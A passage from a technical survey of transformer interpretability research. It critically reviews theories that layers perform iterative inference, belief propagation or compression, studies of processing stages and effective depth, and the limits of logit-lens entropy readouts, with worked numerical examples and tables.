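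$$\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}(h_\ell)]\le(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}(h_{\ell-1})].$$

With $\alpha=0.1$, for instance, 24 layers would have to reduce the loss to 8% of its initial value. The constrained model's loss fell smoothly, and its accuracy dropped less when the researchers added noise to the inputs. A transformer can thus learn to reduce its loss steadily, but in this case it needed a special training method.

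### Algorithms a transformer can run and algorithms it learns

Several proofs show that transformers can perform gradient descent from layer to layer. *Provable optimal transport with transformers* (2024) proves that a transformer with suitable weights can do this for optimal transport, the problem of matching one set of points to another with the smallest total distance between pairs. The proof needs a specially designed prompt with extra space for the layers to store intermediate results. The paper presents the theorem as support for iterative inference. *Transformers Meet In-Context Learning* (2025) similarly constructs a transformer whose layers carry out proximal gradient descent, a variant for objectives that are not smooth. Neither construction shows what an ordinary trained model does.

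A trained model may well use a method other than gradient descent. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) studies transformers trained to predict a new value from examples of a linear relationship in the prompt. Gradient descent can solve this problem, and so can Newton's method, which also uses the curvature of the loss and converges much faster.

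Newton's method converges faster than gradient descent. Suppose gradient descent halves the error at each step and Newton's method squares it. Starting from an error of 1/2, Newton's method reaches 1/4, 1/16 and 1/256 in three steps, while gradient descent takes one, three and seven steps to reach those values. If layers perform Newton steps, the number of gradient descent steps needed to match them should therefore grow exponentially with depth.

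The trained transformers showed this pattern. Successive middle layers kept pace with the steps of an iterative version of Newton's method, whereas the number of gradient descent steps needed to match them grew exponentially. The paper concludes that the models use some method in this faster class, but does not claim that it is exactly Newton's. Inferring the models' algorithm from a proof that transformers can perform gradient descent would therefore have given the wrong answer.

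### Layers that compress and sparsify

Yu, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction*, start from an objective for the activations and derive an architecture from it. They call the architecture CRATE. The objective uses the coding rate, an estimate of how many bits per vector it takes to record a set of vectors to within a precision $\epsilon$. For $N$ vectors of $d$ numbers each, stored as the columns of a matrix $Z$, it is

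$$R(Z)=\tfrac12\log_2\det\!\Big(I+\frac{d}{N\epsilon^2}Z^{\top}Z\Big)=\tfrac12\sum_i\log_2\!\Big(1+\frac{d}{N\epsilon^2}\mu_i\Big),$$

where the $\mu_i$ are the eigenvalues of the matrix of dot products. The formula is exact in the idealised case of normally distributed vectors.

Matrix-based entropy uses the same eigenvalues but first divides them by their sum, so unlike the coding rate, it ignores the overall length of the vectors. With $N=d=4$ and $\epsilon=1$, four perpendicular vectors of length one have a coding rate of 2 bits, and four identical ones have 1.16 bits. Doubling the length of the perpendicular vectors raises their coding rate to 4.64 bits, but their matrix-based entropy stays at 2 bits.

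Yu and colleagues want each token's vector to lie close to one of $K$ subspaces, each spanned by a small set of directions $U_k$. They measure how compact the tokens are within the subspaces by adding up the coding rates of their projections, $R^c(Z;U)=\sum_k R(U_k^{\top}Z)$. The full objective is to maximise

$$R(Z)-R^c(Z;U)-\lambda\|Z\|_0,$$

where $\|Z\|_0$ counts the nonzero entries. The tokens as a whole should be diverse, their projections onto each subspace should be compact, and most of their entries should be zero.

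Each layer makes one attempt to improve this objective, in two parts. The attention block is meant to lower $R^c$ by gradient descent. The exact gradient requires a separate matrix inverse for every subspace, which *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a textbook that restates the derivation, describes as costly. Yu and colleagues replace the inverse with a softmax over the similarities between tokens. Leaving out constant factors, the update is

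$$Z' = Z+\sum_k U_kU_k^{\top}Z\;\mathrm{softmax}\big((U_k^{\top}Z)^{\top}(U_k^{\top}Z)\big).$$

Each subspace corresponds to one attention head. Unlike in standard attention, each head uses the same matrix, $U_k^{\top}$, for its queries, keys and values.

The feed-forward block then makes the vectors sparser with one step of an older algorithm called ISTA:

$$Z''=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(Z'+\eta D^{\top}(Z'-DZ')-\eta\lambda\big).$$

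The block approximates each vector using patterns in the learned matrix $D$, called a dictionary. The subtraction and the ReLU set small entries to zero. For example, if $D$ is the identity and $\eta\lambda=0.1$, the entries 0.9, 0.3 and 0.05 become 0.8, 0.2 and 0.

Yu and colleagues trained CRATE to classify photographs from ImageNet. A version with 22.8 million parameters reached 70.8% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for a standard vision transformer of about the same size. In trained models, both $R^c$ and the share of nonzero entries usually fell from layer to layer. Untrained models reduced them less effectively, so the researchers concluded that CRATE learns to optimise its objective.

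### Whether CRATE follows its objective

Hu, Zou and Xu (2024), in *An In-depth Investigation of Sparse Rate Reduction in Transformer-like Models*, found that the attention step on its own does the opposite of what Yu and colleagues designed it to do. One token and one direction are enough to see the problem. Let the token be a single number, $x=0.5$, with all constants set to 1. Its coding rate, in natural units, is $\tfrac12\ln(1+x^2)$, which has the gradient

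$$\frac{x}{1+x^2}=x-x^3+\cdots$$

A true gradient step reduces the token from 0.5 to 0.1, so the coding rate falls from 0.16 bits to 0.01. In the expansion, subtracting the first term shrinks the token, and subtracting the second adds some of its length back. CRATE's attention block corresponds to only the second term, with a softmax replacing part of it. A softmax over one token is always 1, so the block adds 0.5 to the token, which increases it to 1 and raises its coding rate to 0.5 bits.

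Yu and colleagues' derivation includes a factor that shrinks the existing vector, but they leave it out of their final layer. When Hu and colleagues ran 12 attention-only layers with random weights, $R^c$ rose at every layer. They then trained several versions of the full architecture on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of small photographs.

| Version of the attention step | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
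|---|---|---|
| As derived | 76.9% | 43.4% |
| Sign reversed, so that it lowers $R^c$ | 81.5% | 55.1% |
| Output matrix transposed | 85.5% | 60.6% |
| Separately learned output matrix | 86.7% | 62.4% |

Reversing the sign helped, which is evidence that compression is useful. However, the objective doesn't justify how the two best versions depart from the derivation. One of them, which has a separately learned output matrix, is the version of CRATE that Yu and colleagues used in practice.

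The complete layers did better than the attention step alone, and Hu and colleagues suspect that the ReLU in the feed-forward block supplies the missing compression. Before training, the full objective improved over roughly the first nine of 12 layers and then got worse. As training went on, it got worse at almost every layer. This seems to conflict with Yu and colleagues' finding that training improves compression and sparsity, but the results are not directly comparable. Yu and colleagues measured those two terms separately on ImageNet, whereas Hu and colleagues also included the diversity term $R(Z)$ and used smaller images.

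The objective may still help guide design. Among CRATE-like models of a single width, those with better average values of the objective tended to have smaller gaps between training and validation loss. The rank correlation was 0.45, the highest of the measures tested. Adding the objective to the training loss raised accuracy in all eight comparisons, though by only 0.03 to 1.1 percentage points.

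CRATE shows that a network designed around compression can work nearly as well as a standard transformer, but it doesn't establish that ordinary transformers compress in the same way. Hu and colleagues note that $R^c$ is not properly defined for ordinary transformers, which have separate matrices for queries, keys and values and so have no single set of subspaces from which to calculate it.

### Adding log-odds

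In another group of theories, layers combine evidence. Suppose the last word of a sentence is either *tea* or *coffee*, and the two are equally likely. One clue, a kettle, would by itself raise the probability of *tea* to 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. Another, that it is morning, would by itself lower it to 40%, or odds of 2 to 3. If the clues are independent once the word is known, the odds multiply to 8 to 3, a probability of 73%.

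Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The log-odds, $\mathrm{logit}(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, are 1.39 for the first clue and −0.41 for the second. Their sum is 0.98, which the sigmoid function $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$ converts back into 73%. The clues must be independent, because if the sentence mentions the same kettle twice, adding its log-odds of 1.39 twice gives 94%, even though the second mention provides no new evidence.

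Belief propagation applies this rule to a network of linked variables. Each variable repeatedly sends its neighbours a message that summarises the evidence on its side, and each neighbour combines the messages it receives. If the links form a tree, no evidence can arrive by two routes, and the final probabilities are exact. With loops, the algorithm can count evidence twice, so the results are usually approximate.

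The comparison with transformers is natural because the difference between two tokens' logits is the log-odds between them, and each layer adds its output to the residual stream. However, these contributions can add up without being independent pieces of evidence.

### A proof that covers every set of weights

Coppola (2026), in *Transformers are Bayesian Networks*, proves several results about transformers whose feed-forward blocks use the sigmoid function, and checks them in the proof language Lean. The broadest is that every such transformer performs belief propagation, one round per layer, whatever its weights. In the proof, each token position is a variable, the attention weights are the links between variables, and the feed-forward block combines two incoming beliefs $m_0$ and $m_1$ into

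$$\sigma\big(w_0\,\mathrm{logit}(m_0)+w_1\,\mathrm{logit}(m_1)+b\big).$$

Coppola calls the proof "definitional" because it constructs the network of variables from the transformer's own computation. The theorem therefore holds equally for random weights and does not show what a model learned. Sutter and colleagues' result on unrestricted maps raises the same difficulty. The variables also need not represent anything. In one of Coppola's examples, an 80% belief that Jack likes Jill and a 40% belief that Jill likes Jack combine to a 73% belief that they date. The arithmetic is valid only if 80% and 40% are the probabilities that they date given each clue, not the probabilities that one likes the other.

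A second theorem gives explicit weights with which a transformer performs exact belief propagation on a network supplied in its input. Two attention heads fetch the beliefs of a variable's two neighbours, and the feed-forward block adds their log-odds. A third theorem shows that, within this sigmoid design, a transformer that always gives exact probabilities must have these weights.

Coppola also trained a small transformer on 18,000 random problems, each with two linked variables. On 2,000 new problems, its probabilities were off by less than 0.001 on average. This shows that training can find a good solution. The experiment doesn't test whether successive layers perform successive rounds of messages, because each problem needs only one round. The model used ReLU, to which the third theorem doesn't apply. Coppola acknowledges that the model's internal computations may differ from belief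 propagation even though its answers match.

### Trained transformers and a fixed number of steps

Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared belief propagation with the internal activations of trained transformers in *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models*. They generated sentences from artificial grammars in which a hidden symbol at the top expands into two symbols, each of which expands into two more, until four levels of expansion give a sentence of 16 tokens. Pairs of languages share the upper rules but differ in their lower rules and vocabularies, so a sentence and its translation have the same abstract structure.

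For such a grammar, belief propagation gives the best possible prediction of the next token. It first works upwards, using the tokens so far to infer the hidden symbols above them, and then downwards from the most abstract symbols to the next token. With $L$ levels, the two passes take $2L-1$ steps, or seven for the four-level grammar.

The researchers built a theoretical network that stores one new set of messages at each layer, and compared it with eight-layer transformers trained on the same sentences. In both, the activations for a sentence and its translation were most similar in the middle layers. In the theory, this peak occurs because the upward pass has reached the symbols that the languages share, and the downward pass has not yet returned to language-specific ones. Linear maps from the trained layers could also predict the messages at the corresponding steps of the theoretical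 network. The match was best when messages faded gradually after use, but the researchers chose this detail partly because it fitted the trained models.

The number of steps could differ from the number of layers. When Doshi and colleagues trained transformers of different depths, the rise and fall in similarity extended across all the available layers. A model with more layers than the algorithm needs thus seems to spread the same computation over more layers.

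This is much better evidence about learned computation than a proof that suitable weights exist, but it is still correlational. A linear map can recover a message that the network never uses. The researchers did not change a message to test whether the prediction would change in the way belief propagation requires.

Their results show that the same architecture can learn either the full algorithm or a shortcut, depending on its training data. For grammars with a fixed tree shape, the shortcut gives the same predictions in $L+1$ steps by merging the whole downward pass into the last layer. Transformers trained on sentences in a single language looked more like the shortcut, with similarity peaking near the end. When the training data also included enough sentences that mixed the two languages, the peak moved to the middle, as expected under the full algorithm.

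The theoretical network computes next-token probabilities only at the last step. Its earlier messages concern hidden symbols that are not in the vocabulary. A network could therefore make progress at every layer without its logit-lens readout steadily improving, contrary to what iterative inference would suggest.

Doshi and colleagues also tested a prediction on pretrained language models. If each layer adds more abstract information while keeping earlier details for later use, removing the part of a layer's activations that a linear map can predict from the previous layer should make the activations for a sentence and its translation more similar. This happened at most layers of Mistral-7B and OLMo-3-7B, with English–Polish and English–Romanian sentence pairs. The result supports the idea that new information becomes more abstract with depth, but any algorithm that keeps surface details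 in the residual stream while computing shared meaning could also produce it.

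## Stages of processing and how much depth is used

Theories that treat layers as inference steps usually assume that a model does similar work at every depth. Some researchers instead divide the layers into stages with different functions, or ask how many layers a model needs and whether it uses more of them on harder problems. The answers depend on what counts as using a layer, and on whether researchers change the network or only decode its activations.

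### Deleting and swapping layers

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) altered four GPT-2 and four Pythia models by either deleting one layer, so that the residual stream passed through unchanged, or swapping two neighbouring layers. They then compared each altered model's next-token predictions on ordinary text with those of the intact model.

The altered models generally kept 72–95% of their original top-1 accuracy, and the middle layers were the least sensitive. Swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one, which suggests that some neighbouring layers can work in either order. Deleting or swapping the first layer was catastrophic in every model and made the predictions extremely uncertain. Swapping the last two layers did similar damage in some models, but not in GPT-2.

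These interventions show how much the output depends on each layer, but only for the text tested. *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (2025) reports that Qwen3-8B lost accuracy only gradually on MMLU as more layers were removed. But removing a single layer made its performance collapse on AIME24, a set of competition mathematics problems that take thousands of tokens to solve. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) found that deficits in reasoning and arithmetic persisted even after pruned models were retrained on nearly 100 billion tokens. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) found that middle and deep layers were essential for reasoning and generating text, while shallow layers mattered most for retrieval and for the probability assigned to given text.

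However, the removed layers may not be specialised for reasoning, because a long solution gives small errors many chances to occur. If pruning caused a fatal mistake at 0.1% of tokens, about 5% of 3,000-token solutions would be free of fatal mistakes. A one-token answer to a multiple-choice question would hardly be affected.

### The four stages

Lad and colleagues propose that language models go through four stages, which they call detokenisation, feature engineering, prediction ensembling and residual sharpening. They looked for signs of these stages in 16 models from five families, with up to 6.9 billion parameters.

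In detokenisation, the first layers combine neighbouring tokens into words and names. Attention heads in these layers attend mostly to nearby tokens. One head in Pythia-2.8B, for example, moves information from the earlier pieces of a word to its last piece.

In the feature engineering stage, the model builds features that represent what words mean in context. Lad and colleagues trained linear probes to detect whether a word such as "bank" has the same meaning in two sentences, and the probes were most accurate in the middle layers. The entropy of the logit-lens readout was still high there, so they infer that the model has built these features but not yet turned them into a prediction.

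Prediction ensembling begins around the middle of the network, where readout entropy starts to fall and "prediction neurons" appear. These are feed-forward neurons whose output, multiplied by the unembedding, strongly raises the scores of a few tokens. They are most common at about 85% of the model's depth. In the final stage, residual sharpening, "suppression neurons" that strongly lower the scores of a few tokens become more common than prediction neurons.

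To test the last stage, Lad and colleagues ran each layer in a block of five twice. Output entropy fell when the block was in the second half of the network, and benchmark scores improved when it was at 80–90% of the depth. Late layers can therefore make the output more certain. The experiment doesn't show that suppression neurons are responsible, because it didn't change those neurons specifically.

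The evidence for the middle boundary is weaker because it comes only from decoding. Both the logit lens and the classification of neurons use the final unembedding, so decoder mismatch can affect both. If the mismatch gradually shrank with depth, readout entropy could fall and prediction neurons could appear even without a new stage of processing. Lad and colleagues describe the boundaries as approximate and say that several stages may occur in the same layer.

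### Three phases in the geometry of tuned lenses

*A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* instead divides the layers into three phases, which take up about 20%, 59% and 21% of the layers. The division is based on tuned lenses trained for eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. At each layer, the study identified the directions in the residual stream that the lens corrects most, then measured how similar these directions were in neighbouring layers. The similarity rose in the first phase, levelled off in the second and fell in the third.

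In the first phase, the residual-stream vectors spread over more directions. In the second, the number of directions was stable, and in the third, the layers' additions became much larger and concentrated on fewer directions. The study concludes that the model first assembles a set of candidate tokens, then selects among them, and finally writes the selected token in a form the unembedding can read. Deeper models had longer middle phases, but their first and third phases were only slightly longer.

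This account puts the first candidates much earlier than Lad and colleagues do, probably because the decoders differ. In the first phase, the tuned lens's top guess matched the final output at 20% of positions, rising to 35%. The logit lens's top guess matched at only about 1% of positions in that phase and at most about 10% in the second. The two accounts may therefore describe the same computation. The early matches do not show that later layers use those candidates, especially since some may be default guesses of common tokens.

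The number of phases also depends on the method, which looks for one breakpoint in each half of the network. Any curve that rises and then falls would give three phases, even if it had no sharp boundaries. The study reports that its interpretation is correlational and that it did not test the phases by intervention.

### Whether later layers contribute less

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured the size of each layer's addition to the residual stream relative to the length of the stream. In Llama 3.1 70B, this relative size dropped sharply around the middle layers and grew again only in the last few.

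Even if every layer does equally important work, we should expect some decline in the size of each addition relative to the stream. If each layer adds a perpendicular vector of length one, the stream has length 4 after 16 layers, so the next addition is 25% of its length. After 64 layers, the stream has length 8 and the next addition is 12.5% of its length. This decline is smooth, so it doesn't explain the sharp drop in the middle.

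Csordás and colleagues also skipped layers and measured how this changed later computations and predictions. Skipping a layer in the second half had little effect on what the layers above it computed. Skipping a late layer only at earlier token positions barely changed the predictions at later positions. However, skipping a late layer at the current position affected the output about as much as skipping an early one. The second half therefore mainly helps predict the next token rather than produce intermediate results that other layers or positions use.

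One earlier result seems to contradict the idea that the two halves differ. He and Su (2024), in *A Law of Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, found that every layer improves prediction by about the same factor. They used each token's number in the vocabulary as the target. At each layer, they fitted a linear regression that predicts the next token's number $y$ from the current residual-stream vector. Their measure is the fraction of variance that the regression's prediction $\hat y$ leaves unexplained:

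$$\mathrm{PR}_\ell=\frac{\sum(y-\hat y)^2}{\sum(y-\bar y)^2}\approx\rho^{\,\ell-1}\,\mathrm{PR}_1,$$

where $\bar y$ is the average token number and $\rho$ is a constant below 1. On a logarithmic scale, the measure fell almost in a straight line with depth in models from GPT-1 to Llama 3, with correlations of −0.98 or stronger. He and Su conclude that all layers contribute equally, and that a model has reached half its predictive ability at the middle layer.

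The measure is too indirect to support this conclusion, because token numbers are largely arbitrary. Suppose *tea*, *coffee*, *water* and *milk* are equally likely and are numbered 1 to 4. A layer that separates *tea* and *coffee* from *water* and *milk* provides 1 bit of information and reduces the unexplained variance to 20%. A layer that instead separates *tea* and *milk* from *coffee* and *water* also provides 1 bit, but the unexplained variance stays at 100%, because both pairs have an average of 2.5.

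The total improvement can also be very small. In GPT-1, $\rho$ is about 0.993, so the unexplained variance falls by only about 7% over 12 layers. Over such a narrow range, a reduction by an equal factor per layer looks almost the same as a reduction by an equal amount per layer.

Both results can be true of the same model. He and Su base their claim of equal improvement across layers only on decoding, fitting a new decoder at each layer and measuring how well it works. Csordás and colleagues instead remove a layer and measure how much later computations change, and this is the basis for the claim that late layers have little effect on those computations. A late layer can make the next token slightly easier to decode without producing anything that other layers need.

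### Two measures called effective depth

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, define effective depth as the point where a model stops building new features and starts refining its prediction. They locate this point in three ways. The first is where the layers' additions change from partly cancelling the residual stream to reinforcing it. The other two use the logit lens. One is where the readout's KL divergence from the final output falls below half its maximum, and the other is where the readout's top five tokens first overlap with the final top five by more than 30%. The table shows the results on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages, as a percentage of each model's layers.

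| Model | Layers | Additions reinforce the stream | KL divergence halves | Top tokens overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 28 | 61% | 79% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 28 | 64% | 93% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 48 | 58% | 85% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 64 | 69% | 95% | 97% |

Depending on the measure, the same 7-billion-parameter model therefore uses about two-thirds of its depth or nearly all of it. Hu and colleagues emphasise that the percentages vary little with model size, which is roughly true of the first measure. But the layers after the transition still affect the output, so these percentages are not the share of layers a model needs.

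Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, use the same term for a measure of how different the layers' activations are. They ran 16 language models on 10,000 passages and compared every pair of layers with centred kernel alignment (CKA). This score is high if the same passages have similar vectors in both layers. For a model with $L$ layers, their formula simplifies to

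$$D=\frac{L^2}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{m=1}^{L}\mathrm{CKA}(H_\ell,H_m)},$$

where $H_\ell$ contains the vectors of all the passages at layer $\ell$. This is one divided by the average similarity over all pairs, including each layer with itself. If all layers are identical, $D$ is 1, and if they are completely unrelated, it is $L$.

For models with at least 7 billion parameters and 32 to 64 layers, the measure was between 1.15 and 2.30. This might suggest that the models waste nearly all their layers, but the residual stream makes low values almost unavoidable. Suppose every layer adds something new, of the same typical size and unrelated to all earlier additions. The stream at layer 10 then contains half of the additions present at layer 20, and the similarity between the two layers is 10/20. In general it is $\ell/m$ for $\ell<m$, and averaging over all pairs gives

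$$D=\frac{2L}{L+1}.$$

This is always below 2. A 32-layer model in which every layer adds something entirely new would have an effective depth of only 1.94.

Fifteen of the 16 models were 20–44% below this reference value. The exception, Gemma-3-12B, also fell below it when the researchers gave every token's vector the same length. Gahtan and colleagues attribute most of the gap to correlations between the layers' additions, and reject the conclusion that the layers are unused. Comparisons with random weights support their caution, since training raised effective depth in one model and lowered it in another. Llama-3.1-8B had an effective depth of about 1.5 after training and 1.1 with random weights, while Qwen3.5-4B had 1.1 after training and 1.5 with random weights. Among the Qwen3.5 models, those with lower effective depth relative to their number of layers did better on MMLU, though the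 models also differed in size.

Gahtan and colleagues also weakened the residual connections in a small 12-layer model. Mild weakening did not change relative effective depth, and weakening strong enough to raise it substantially also disrupted training. This supports the view that low values come largely from residual connections rather than idle layers.

### Whether harder problems use more layers

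Problems that need several steps might use more layers, since a layer can only use results from the layers before it. To test this, Csordás and colleagues calculated a depth score,

$$d=\frac{\sum_\ell \ell\,e_\ell}{\sum_\ell e_\ell},$$

where $e_\ell$ is the effect that skipping layer $\ell$ has on later token positions. If only layers 10 and 20 matter, and matter equally, the score is 15. The score did not rise with the difficulty of mathematics problems or with the number of steps in factual questions. They used only 20 examples per level, but the result is based on intervention.

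Hu and colleagues likewise found little change in effective depth between HellaSwag, school mathematics and competition mathematics. Models trained to write long chains of reasoning did not have greater effective depth, so their better answers may come from generating more tokens rather than using more layers for each token. But some of the measurements were unstable. For one small reasoning model, the transition according to the KL measure was at layer 20 on HellaSwag, layer 1 on school mathematics and layer 24 on competition mathematics.

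Curth and colleagues argue that both studies may have missed differences because they averaged over many tokens and did not control difficulty precisely. Their family stories allow better control because each requires the model to combine two to ten relationships into a one-word answer. They tested models with up to 14 billion parameters from the GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Qwen and Llama families, using 100 stories of each length.

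With the logit lens, family words became highly probable about two-thirds of the way through every model. In most of the smaller models, accuracy began to rise at the same layer for short and long stories, but in some larger ones, including Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4-Reasoning, it did so several layers earlier for short stories. These models may therefore need more layers to reach a plausible answer when the chain is longer.

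Curth and colleagues then used activation patching to trace how a relationship in the story reaches the answer. They changed one relationship, for example from "brother" to "father", and ran the model on both versions. Next they copied the vector at one position and layer from the original run into the changed run. If $\Delta$ is the logit of the original answer minus the logit of the new one, the recovery score is

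$$\max\left\{0,\ \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}}-\Delta_{\text{changed}}}{\Delta_{\text{original}}-\Delta_{\text{changed}}}\right\}.$$

For example, if $\Delta$ is 4 in the original run, −2 in the changed run and 1 after patching, the score is 0.5. A high score at the relationship word means that the answer still depends on information held there, while a high score at the last position means that the information has already reached that position.

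In longer stories, pretrained models generally began moving information away from the relationship word at earlier layers. In stories made up mostly of siblings, information also began reaching the last position earlier, but this did not hold for stories with more varied relationships. The evidence for adaptive use of depth in pretrained models is therefore limited. Story length is also a confounder, because each extra relationship adds a sentence. Adding irrelevant sentences to short stories would show whether the models respond to the puzzle's difficulty or just to the amount of text.

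The evidence was stronger after GPT-2 and Pythia models were finetuned on 1,000 stories. One group updated all their weights, and the other used LoRA, which trains small additions to selected weights, here only in the attention blocks. In both groups, patching showed that models used more layers to combine information in longer stories, starting earlier and finishing later. Fully finetuned models used more of their depth overall. They were also the only ones in which the logit lens showed accuracy rising later for harder stories.

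The fully finetuned models used more depth but were not better in general. Both they and the LoRA models learned to solve new stories of up to ten steps, but only the LoRA models still did well on stories of 11 to 15 steps. Full finetuning also destroyed the models' general ability to predict text. Curth and colleagues suggest that the fully finetuned models may have learned to use all their layers on the training stories, leaving no extra layers for longer ones.

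Other evidence suggests that training matters. Csordás and colleagues found that models trained from scratch on mathematics used more layers for later steps of a calculation, though finetuning a Llama model mostly did not have this effect. The effect was clearest when training did not require the models to predict the question, and in a design that reuses the same layers. *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?* (2026) argues that depth helps only when information from one layer changes what the next layer should retrieve. For example, to find Juan's father's employer, a model must first identify the father. Its patching experiments on trained transformers confirmed that intermediate results controlled what later layers retrieved.

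### Why entropy can rise in the last layers

In the family stories, readout entropy usually fell once family words became decodable, then rose again in the last layers. As it rose, the total probability of family words fell in almost all the models. Curth and colleagues tentatively suggest that the last layers spread out the probabilities to improve calibration.

Studies of GPT-2 describe components that could do this. *Copy Suppression* (2023) identified an attention head that reduces the model's overconfidence, whereas most other heads increase it. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) found neurons in the last layer that write mostly in directions the unembedding ignores. These neurons can still change the output by lengthening the vector, which makes the final normalisation shrink the part that the unembedding reads.

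For instance, if such a neuron doubles the length of the stream without changing the part that determines the logits, normalisation halves all the logits. This raises entropy but doesn't change the ranking of the words by probability. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) tested this mechanism by removing three of these neurons from GPT-2 Medium. Removing them changed entropy much more than prediction loss and had little effect on which tokens the model predicted.

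This is good evidence that late components can regulate confidence, but it doesn't show that they cause the rise in the family stories. Curth and colleagues did not check whether the final probabilities were better calibrated than the earlier ones. The fall in the probability of family words suggests that the last layers may instead shift from the answer to other plausible continuations, such as the blanks that Phi-4-Reasoning often predicted.

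Lad and colleagues found that entropy generally fell in the last stage on ordinary text, so it does not always rise at the end. Whether it rises or falls probably depends on the model and the text, since late layers contain some components that raise confidence and others that lower it.

### Whether a model commits at one layer

In *The Hard Decision Layer*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) propose that language models settle on an answer to a multiple-choice question at a single layer. They tested four models on 100 questions from each of four datasets. At every layer, they used the logit lens to rank the letters A to D, and defined the decision layer as the one where the model's eventual answer rises most in the ranking. The table shows the readouts' accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions.

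| Model | Decision layer | Accuracy before | Accuracy at the decision layer | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 25 of 36 | 26% | 87% | 86% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 of 32 | 24% | 63% | 80% |
| Granite-3.3-2B | 32 of 40 | 30% | 56% | 72% |
| Mistral-7B | 20 of 32 | 45% | 68% | 76% |

Every model has a decision layer by this definition, because some layer always produces the largest rise. The size of the jump and its consistent location are better evidence. The layer was the same across all four datasets for Qwen and Mistral. On SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, it moved from layer 18 to 23 in Llama and from 32 to 33 in Granite. Finetuning with LoRA changed the layer only for Llama on SuperGPQA, where it returned to 18.

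Only Qwen's results come close to showing a model settling on its answer at one layer. Llama's accuracy on CommonsenseQA rose by another 17 percentage points after its decision layer, so many of its answers were still changing. Aravindan and Kejriwal's figures for Llama and Granite contradict their suggestion that developers could remove the later layers without reducing accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

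The results also rest on decoding alone, and a model might identify the right answer earlier and only later convert it into a letter that the logit lens can read. The option labels do affect the result. With Roman numerals instead of letters, Qwen's accuracy on another dataset, QASC, was only 57% at the decision layer but rose to 77% by the end, compared with 70% and 72% for letters. Activation patching could test whether the answer is really fixed at the decision layer. If Qwen's answer is fixed by layer 25, copying the vector at the answer position from a question whose answer is A into one whose answer is B should make the model answer A when the copy is made at layer 25 or later, but not earlier.

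## When a change in entropy says little about the computation

Suppose readout entropy falls sharply at layer 21 while a language model works on a mathematics problem. To conclude from this that layer 21 ruled out some wrong answers, a researcher must assume that the readout reflects what the layer contains, that entropy captures how the prediction changed, that the change came from work on the problem, and that later layers use the result.

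### From entropy to computation

A readout may misrepresent a layer if the decoder doesn't fit that layer. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) used the logit lens to track the probability of a word that a 28-layer model was instructed not to use in its prompt. The word had almost no probability until about layer 22, which the paper takes to mean that the model had not yet decided on a token. But the curve would look the same if earlier layers already favoured the word in a form that the lens can't decode. *The Latin Substrate* (2026) is more cautious. It examines only the last ten layers and treats the results as evidence of what is decodable, not of what causes the output. If a second decoder, such as a tuned lens, shows the same change at the same layer, decoder mismatch is less likely to explain it.

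Entropy can also change for reasons unrelated to the problem. In many models, entropy falls in the last layers even on ordinary text, so a late fall on mathematics problems is weak evidence of mathematical reasoning. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares this kind of mistake to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis found parts of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The paper reports a similar result for a BERT model with random weights: a simple probe of its activations predicted whether a film review was positive with better than chance accuracy. To guard against this, researchers can repeat their analysis on a network with random weights, and on the trained network with the words of each problem shuffled. If entropy still falls after the shuffling,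 the fall does not depend on solving the problem.

Finally, later layers may not use what the readout shows. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) presents a browser tool that lets beginners try the logit lens and activation patching. In its main example, a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, the layer-20 readout at the word "Tower" ranked "France" first and "Paris" third. Copying the layer-20 vector at that word into a prompt about the city where the Colosseum stands changed the model's answer from "Rome" to "Paris". The later layers therefore relied on something that the readout ranked only third, which no decoder could have revealed without the intervention.

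The remaining assumption, that entropy captures how the prediction changed, fails even when the readout is perfect.

### Equal entropy, different answers

Suppose one layer's readout gives *tea* a probability of 0.7 and *coffee*, *water* and *milk* 0.1 each. The next layer's readout swaps the probabilities of *tea* and *coffee*. The entropy is 0.94 nats at both layers, although the most probable word has changed.

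Entropy can also change while the ranking of the words stays the same. Logits of 2, 1, 0 and 0 for the four words give an entropy of 1.05 nats, and halving all the logits raises it to 1.29 nats. The table compares the two changes, with *tea* as the right answer.

| Change | Entropy (nats) | Top word | Cross-entropy on *tea* (nats) | KL divergence from the first readout to the second (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
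| Swap *tea* and *coffee* | 0.94 → 0.94 | *tea* → *coffee* | 0.36 → 2.30 | 1.17 |
| Halve the logits | 1.05 → 1.29 | *tea* → *tea* | 0.49 → 0.85 | 0.08 |

The KL divergence is about 15 times as large for the swap as for the halving, but entropy changes only for the halving. Reporting entropy alone would miss the larger change in the prediction.

### Neurons that change confidence

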